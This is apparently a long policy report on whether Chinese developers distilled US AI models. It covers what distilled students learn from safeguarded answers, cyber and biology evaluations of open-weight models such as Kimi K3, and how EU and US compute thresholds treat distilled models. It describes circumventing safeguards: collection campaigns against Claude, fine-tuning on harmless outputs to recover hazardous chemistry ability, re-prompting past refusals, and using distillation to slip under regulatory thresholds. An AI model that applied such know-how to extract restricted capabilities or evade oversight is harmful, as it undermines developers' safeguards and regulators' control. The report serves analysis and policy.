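| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

(The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI product. The first may mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024, and the second GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.)

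The most likely explanation is that the agencies meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 late in the year. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the updated R1, and GPT-5 to V3.2. But three of the listed models came out after mid-2025, when the agencies' time frame ends, so either the list or the end date must be wrong.

The mistake matters because the original V3 and R1 made DeepSeek famous, and the disputed training cost of $5.6 million is for the original V3. DeepSeek had finished that model months before Claude Sonnet 4 was released, so Sonnet 4's answers can't be a hidden part of the cost. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to the original V3 or R1. None of these is a reasoning model, so they are unlikely sources for the long reasoning traces that distinguished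 R1. The list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was on sale at the time.

None of this clears DeepSeek, since the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish and OpenAI's complaint to Congress is separate evidence. But the errors suggest that nobody checked the public version closely. The agencies' list for Moonshot raises a similar doubt because it includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Training on that model's answers extracts nothing that OpenAI was withholding.

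### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had 37 days to collect answers, train on them and prepare the release. Lambert and other researchers doubt the claim.

Fable 5 went on sale too soon before K3's release to have shaped most of K3's development. Epoch AI estimated that training a model with a rival's innovations takes about three months, and Moonshot must have finished, or nearly finished, pretraining K3 before Fable 5 was on sale.

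However, 37 days is long enough for some late fine-tuning. Training a hypothetical model that uses 50 billion of its weights on each token would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for 4 billion tokens, which 1,000 H800 chips at a quarter of their peak speed could do in about 80 minutes. Even 100 billion tokens would take less than a day and a half. Collecting answers and checking the results would take longer than the training, but the MiniMax case suggests a developer can redirect an existing operation to a new model within a day.

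Anthropic's report gives the agencies little support, although the company would have had strong reason to mention a successful copy of its best public model. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus-class models, and that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI, which tried to collect answers about cyberattacks and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful. Moonshot may have reached Fable 5 by routes that Anthropic didn't detect. Even then, some of what it collected could have come from Opus 4.8, which answers the Fable 5 requests that Anthropic flags as distillation.

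The OpenAI campaign is even less useful as evidence, since its peak came eight days after K3's release. Moonshot can't have used the high-volume requests of 24 and 25 July to train the version it had already published.

Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denies that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This doesn't quite contradict the agencies, because a developer can train on a rival's answers and still get most of its improvement from something else. When Moonshot issued its denial in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

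Fable 5 most plausibly contributed little or nothing to K3, while older Claude models may have contributed more. The agencies list several of these older models among Moonshot's sources, and Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February. The danger K3's abilities pose does not depend on where they came from.

### Core strategy or one ingredient?

US officials make the strongest claims about distillation's effect. One official familiar with talks between the US and Chinese governments told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, think its effect is oversold.

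China's Ministry of Commerce calls distillation normal practice. Chinese regulators made a similar argument to US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the US allegations groundless and stigmatising, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

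In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published guidance that encourages distillation for industrial uses, to get smaller and cheaper models into factories. The documents Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. These facts fit the claim that Beijing probably knew about the practice, but not a claim that it directed the campaigns.

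Nearly everyone in this dispute stands to gain if their account is believed. Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and has long supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that Chinese progress depends significantly on copied abilities and therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the controls have failed. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was citing distillation in a call for tighter controls. Moonshot has the opposite incentive, because a reputation for original engineering attracts customers and an admission of copying could bring sanctions. Lambert helps build open models whose training includes distillation, and would lose out if governments restricted the technique broadly.

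Calling distillation "one factor" is safer on the public evidence. The published experiments with large gains mostly used student models far weaker than their teachers, and a flagship Chinese model that is already close to Claude may have less to learn from it. Distillation would still matter a great deal to companies short of chips if it cut their training compute several-fold, as Epoch AI guessed. But the agencies' stronger claim would require evidence that these companies' progress would largely stop without answers from US models, and the volume of traffic can't provide that.

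### Sanctions, bills and the first signs of an effect

US officials have threatened sanctions since the summer. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and US firms need a licence to supply companies on it. The government had taken neither step over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). When Reuters asked in mid-November, the Commerce Department still referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

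The US government's hesitation to blacklist DeepSeek may be due more to diplomacy than to doubts about the evidence. A US government committee had already approved the listing in 2025, before Anthropic's accusations. AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that the administration held it back, along with more than 100 others, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

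Congress is considering several proposals. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy US models and consider sanctions against them (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). It had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A bill introduced in October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to develop voluntary standards against them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). An agreed definition would at least make different companies' counts of attacks comparable.

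On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Their report, described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, cites distillation as one concern. It also notes that Anysphere, the US company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on a Moonshot base model. If Moonshot trained that base model on Claude's answers, some of what the model learned from them has returned to the US market in an American product. The measures closest to passing in early December deal with chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill.

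The companies' defences may already be having an effect, which would be indirect evidence that distillation matters. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the US government and their American rivals.

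A single delay explained by one anonymous source is weak evidence, and the timing makes it harder to interpret. New US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and the same source expected them to delay the release further. Z.AI also managed to release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company credits the model's performance to a new design, but it could also have used answers it had collected earlier.

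Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation should mainly slow updates to existing models, because copied answers are most useful after pretraining. He said limits on computing power should do more to delay flagship models. GLM-5.5 doesn't fit that division neatly, because it is a flagship. GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, came out on the Monday before Reuters reported the delay.

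## Do dangerous capabilities travel through safeguarded answers?

Commercial models refuse most requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer who collects their answers gets little text about either. That limits what a student model can learn directly from its teacher. But dangerous tasks also draw on ordinary skills, which appear throughout the teacher's permitted answers, and on knowledge the student may have had before training on those answers.

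### What the teacher withholds

Someone attacking a company's network has to read unfamiliar code, write scripts, work out why a command failed and stick to a plan for hours. A programmer repairing faulty software does much the same, and safeguarded models help fully with that work. They tend to refuse the step that turns a flaw into a working attack. A student model trained on the permitted answers could therefore learn most of the skills an attacker needs but miss this specialised step. The teacher model's refusals protect very little if that step is a small addition to general skill, and more if it is long and unlike ordinary programming.

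A student model can learn its teacher's refusals, but a copier who doesn't want them can leave them out of the training data or train them away later. Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did, and some developers distil refusals on purpose. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one teacher for ability and another for safe behaviour, then distilling both into Beam, an open-weight model. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by only 4.4% in that last step.

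### Starting from nothing and starting from a strong model

Two experiments seem to disagree about whether withholding a capability prevents it from being copied. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by contrast, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in a teacher model and found that it largely failed to reach the student model.

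Lee and colleagues studied unlearning, or training a model to lose a particular ability. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back. To see why, they trained a small model (100 million parameters) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both learned to give almost the same outputs as the English-only model, so judging by their outputs, neither knew Korean.

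The models differed once Lee and colleagues trained each of them on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. The pattern was the same for arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the permitted skills and multiplication and division as the forbidden ones.

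Other experiments used more realistic teachers, which had learned the forbidden ability before standard unlearning methods suppressed it. The ability was still recoverable in these teachers, but students that started from random weights mostly didn't learn it. The protection was weaker where the suppression was poor. One arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and its student relearned those operations more easily than the student of a teacher that got 1.3% right.

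Lee and colleagues then tested starting points in between. They damaged a suppressed model's weights θ by mixing in random noise *N*,

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

and trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. When α is 0 the student starts with all of the original weights, and when α is 1 it starts with none of them (β sets the size of the noise). The higher α was, the harder the forbidden ability was to restore afterwards, and the more training the student needed to regain its permitted skills. So how much of a hidden ability survives depends on how much of the old model the student begins with.

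This mostly explains how both results can be true. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has no other source for an ability those outputs omit. An existing open model may already contain much of the relevant scientific knowledge, which fine-tuning can bring out. The chemistry result seems to be an example of the second case. Copiers nearly always start from a strong open-weight model, so Lee and colleagues' reassuring result applies to a situation that is rare outside a developer's own laboratory.

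Unlearning makes a teacher model worse at the forbidden task wherever the task comes up. But a commercial model that refuses to discuss a weapon still has its full knowledge of chemistry, and uses it whenever a permitted question requires it.

Neither experiment establishes how large this effect would be for a frontier model. Lee and colleagues' main students were tiny and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which APIs no longer provide. Their test on a larger model, with 2 billion parameters and questions about weapons-related knowledge, gave a result in the same direction, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%. The 40% figure also means that 60% of the chemistry gap remained, so the safeguards did withhold something.

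### Kimi K3's cyber abilities

Tests of released models show what open-weight developers have achieved, however they achieved it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published preliminary results a week after its release in July 2026. How much of K3's capability came from Claude is disputed, as described earlier.

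The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flaw and has to build an attack on it, passing a series of milestones that ends with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The path through it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks before K3.

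| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full exploits, of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps reached on the network, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Complete runs of the network attack | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two | 1 of 10 | – |

K3 scored 32.2% without completing any exploits because the benchmark gives credit for earlier milestones. The gap in completed exploits, the result an attacker wants, was 20 to 0. K3's 0 out of 41 is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks, so it doesn't show that K3 can't complete exploits at all.

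The one complete run shows that K3 can carry out a long attack from start to finish, but one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They add that their simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through that its designers built in.

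Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* independently reported similar findings. K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which didn't solve any challenge in one test suite. K3 made progress on a harder set called FrontierCyber but had no verified solutions.

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. The public can't use those models without the safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An ordinary user may therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, even though K3 is far less capable than the US models.

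### Did safeguards leave a hole in what K3 learned?

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 came close to the US models on ordinary benchmarks but fell well short on exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it would have collected plenty of material on programming and general knowledge but little on advanced cyberattacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block those requests.

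The test results don't support this idea as strongly as the article claims, though it is reasonable and fits Z.AI's abandoned attempt to collect answers about cyberattacks from Fable 5. An exploit works only if many steps in a row go right, so a modest difference in general skill becomes a large difference in results. Suppose an exploit takes five steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 59% of its exploits (0.9⁵), while a model at 50% will finish 3% (0.5⁵). K3 could fail to complete any exploits simply because it is somewhat worse at all long, difficult work.

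To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare K3 with the US models on harmless tasks that are just as long and hard, such as finding an obscure bug in the same V8 code. If K3 did much better on those tasks than on exploits, a gap in its training data would be a more likely explanation. Even then, the gap might exist because Moonshot did less reinforcement learning on cyber tasks than US companies did, whether or not it used Claude's answers.

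### A lag of four to seven months

Defenders need to know how long they have, which a gap in scores on one date doesn't show. To estimate this, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked for the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counted the months between their releases. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro before K3's weights were available. It used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, and 70 short tasks that ranged from technical beginner level to needing ten years' experience.

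| | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Matched Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network, since it fell short of a model that was not at the frontier for cyber. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it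 may have slightly underestimated them.

Refusals hardly affected the measurements. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The lag between closed and open-weight models could lengthen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would repeat them between August and November 2026. K3's results are from July, which is too early to test this.

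These figures can't show how much distillation shortened the lag. AISI compared finished models, which differ in size, data, chips and the amount of reinforcement learning. Open-weight developers would also have improved over this period without distillation, because training got cheaper. US agencies accuse both Z.AI and DeepSeek of copying, so the study has no open-weight model from an unaccused developer for comparison.

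Comparing GLM-5.2's lag on cyber tasks with the general lag of open-weight models gives a rough check on whether cyber ability spreads more slowly than other abilities. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months across many benchmarks since January. That equals GLM-5.2's lag on short cyber tasks and is shorter than its lag on the network attack. Any effect of safeguards in keeping cyber skill out of distilled models would therefore have to be small on short tasks, though it could be larger on long ones. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up and the general and cyber estimates cover different tests.

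### Biology and chemistry

Reflection AI ran the broadest 2026 biology tests of open-weight models, comparing Beam with 12 others, including K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It used question sets from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and most questions give credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 |
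|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

On the pathogen test, even the lowest-scoring of the 13 models got 48.3%, well above the expert reference. The group includes models from OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia as well as from companies accused of copying, and Beam scored highest. Evidently, a model can gain this kind of knowledge without unauthorised distillation. The scores also mean that many open-weight models already have relevant knowledge for further training to bring out. Withholding answers protected least when models already had such knowledge.

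Chemistry scores varied more. On a public set of four-option questions testing knowledge related to chemical weapons, the models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with K3 at 77% and Beam at 62.4%. Guessing would score 25%. The set leaves out anything its writers considered too sensitive to publish, so a high score shows only background knowledge.

The models differed far more in willingness to help than in knowledge. SecureBio has a set of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten models, including K3, each refused 35.9% or less. Those ten also include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so a low refusal rate is not a sign of copying. Refusal rates probably reflect how much effort developers put into safety training.

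Scoring well on questions is different from helping a novice do something dangerous, and there is very little evidence about the latter. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used K3, and an expert graded the plans.

| | Kimi K3 group | Beam group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
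| Average score | 6.6 | 0.4 |

One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group working without an AI model, so it can't measure help at all, and with ten people per group it could easily miss a rare but serious effect. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, where a novice would face practical problems that a written plan doesn't capture. Reflection AI also had an interest in the result, because it was deciding whether to release Beam.

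Reflection AI also tested no closed models, which matters more for the question of copying. Its results compare open-weight models with one another and with human experts, but don't measure how many months these models trail the frontier in biology. SecureBio's public dashboard, which has scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, could help fill this gap. The scores need careful matching, since Reflection AI used only the 107 of 279 virology questions that don't involve images.

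No public study appears to have measured a lag in biology the way AISI did for cyber, or to have compared the same base model before and after training on the biology answers a safeguarded teacher is permitted to give. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to judge other fields. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack, whereas biological work also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

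## How do compute thresholds in law treat a distilled model?

No current compute threshold in EU or US state law would cover a typical distilled model. These laws count the compute used to produce the distilled model, but almost none of the compute used to produce the model it learned from. New York enacted a law in 2025 that explicitly covered some distilled models, but removed that provision in 2026.

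This section applies each rule to the same example. A company downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. It collects 100 billion tokens of answers from a frontier model (the teacher) and fine-tunes the downloaded model (the student) on them once, which takes another 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. We assume the teacher uses 200 billion parameters on each token and took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

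### What the EU counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

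The guidelines say that providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. One of the exceptions they list concerns distillation.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
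| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Testing the model, or experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

The student's total in the example therefore includes the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its base model but none of the teacher's 1.2 × 10²⁶, which puts it at about 35% of the threshold.

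A separate test determines whether someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider with their own duties. The European Commission sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's compute. In the example, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fine-tuning uses 0.6% of the original compute. The company would need to do 60 times as much fine-tuning to cross the threshold. If the student read each token once, that would take 6 trillion tokens, which would cost $120 million at the earlier illustrative price of $20 per million tokens.

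If the company has no way to know or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a base model without systemic risk drops to a third of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Fine-tuning the student twice on the same 100 billion tokens would then cross it. So a company that knows its base model's compute can do about 35 times as much fine-tuning before crossing the threshold as one that doesn't. A company that crosses it would still need only documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because the base model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

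The Commission chose one-third because it expects a modification using that much compute to change a model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that threshold. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that fine-tuning with far less compute, and without especially large datasets, has quickly changed what open-weight models can do. It offers this as an observation, without measurements, but the distillation experiments of 2025 support it. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, 26 minutes of training nearly doubled a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME.

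The AI Act also gives systemic-risk status to any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of the compute used to train it. The Commission can designate such a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, so a very good copy could qualify at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so officials would have to find the copy themselves. The Commission also expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a distilled model could match last year's frontier model, including all its dangers, and still fall short of the current level.

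### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California counts operations from both the initial training and later fine-tuning and modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lists reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws and adds a mandatory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

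The student in the example reaches about 3.5% of the states' threshold, so none of the three laws covers it.

The law is less clear if the copier starts from an open-weight model that was itself trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's count includes the original training run, so the fine-tuned student seems to be a frontier model too. However, the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, a company that downloaded the weights and spent $100,000 on fine-tuning has not done so. Its model would then count as a frontier model, but the company would have no duties under the law. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a plan to manage catastrophic risks, also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

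Few base models are that large today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed 10²⁶, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model in two ways in the version the governor signed in December 2025. A model ordinarily qualified if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A model produced "by applying knowledge distillation" to one of those models also qualified if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

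This would not have covered the student in the example. The cost included only the compute for the final training run, at average US cloud prices. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens costs $23,000 to $108,000 by the earlier estimate, and the $2 million paid for the teacher's answers is not part of the training run. A company that pretrained its own 32-billion-parameter base model, at $4 million to $19 million, might have been covered if the final run included pretraining.

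Even a student above the $5 million floor would not have brought a new company under the law. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's final training runs cost about $32 million in the year to September 2025. The clause would therefore mostly have added models from companies the law already covered, such as the smaller versions that a leading developer distils from its own flagship.

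The definition of knowledge distillation left further gaps. It required a supervised learning technique, a student smaller than its teacher, and "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could argue that using the teacher only to grade answers during reinforcement learning wasn't supervised learning, or that copying one dangerous skill into an otherwise mediocre model didn't make its capabilities similar to the teacher's.

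The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records. It dropped both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as following California's approach. The legislature's stated findings give no reason for removing the clause. (The original law had a 90-day delay before taking effect, so it may have applied for about a week.)

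### Earlier attempts in the United States

The states took the 10²⁶ figure from federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above it, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the figures match. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, a later federal order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, instead of setting a compute threshold, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the scheme covers.

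*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that an early draft of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 supplemented its fixed compute threshold with a second criterion. The draft also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Because the comparison was with performance, a court might have read this to include a strong student model. The legislature replaced the wording with fixed figures for compute and cost, and the governor vetoed the bill.

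The table shows how the example fares under each rule.

| Rule | What the rule measures | Student | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| EU, new provider | Fine-tuning as a share of the base model's compute | 0.6% | 33% |
| California, New York, Illinois | Original training plus later modifications | 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
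| New York, 2025 text | Cost of the final training run | Up to $108,000 | $5 million |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Training compute | At most 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |

### Counting the compute behind the answers

The EU's rule on private synthetic data looks like a partial remedy, because it adds some of the teacher model's compute to the student's total. The guidelines don't limit the rule to compute on the developer's own chips, so the compute used to generate answers that a company buys through an API should count too.

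At about two operations per token for each parameter the teacher uses, writing the 100 billion tokens in the example takes

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²² FLOP

which is 0.4% of the EU's threshold. The student's total rises from 3.48 × 10²⁴ to 3.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The student stays below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold even under assumptions that raise the teacher's compute. If the company keeps only one answer in ten, and the teacher writes nine tokens of hidden reasoning for every token it shows, the teacher has to write 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including that compute brings the student's total to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $20 per million tokens, the company would have paid $200 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

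The addition is small because writing with a model takes far less compute than training it. If a teacher with *N* active parameters learned from *D* tokens and then writes *n* tokens for a copier,

compute for the answers / compute for the teacher's training = 2*Nn* / 6*ND* = *n* / 3*D*

The teacher in the example would have trained on about 100 trillion tokens, so training it took 3,000 times as much compute as generating its answers. Counting the compute used for the answers can matter for a developer whose total is already close to the threshold or who pretrains on many trillions of synthetic tokens, but it hardly affects a copier who fine-tunes an existing model.

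The company would also struggle to estimate the compute. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, but leading developers generally keep their models' active parameter counts secret. And if somebody publishes the answers as an open dataset, the compute used to generate them no longer counts.

### Lower thresholds for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission's guidelines came out, when neither the AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 addressed distillation. They describe two ways a developer could use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. The developer could distil a model below the threshold into a student as capable as a model above it. Or the developer could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below.

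Current laws deal with part of the second problem. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model, and large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. It is unclear whether generating training data for the product counts as such a process.

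Pistillo and Villalobos first propose regulating every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student's training used. Their second proposal is to divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they estimate at up to ten. Dividing by ten would lower the EU's threshold for distilled models to 10²⁴ FLOP and the American one to 10²⁵.

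The evidence given for a tenfold saving is weak. Much of it concerns the size of the student model. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it learned from. A smaller student saves that much compute only if it performs as well as its teacher. The one chart given that compares distilled and ordinary models at equal performance shows a saving of 60%, which is a factor of two and a half. Epoch AI later guessed that the saving is several-fold and probably below ten, so a factor of ten looks like a cautious upper limit.

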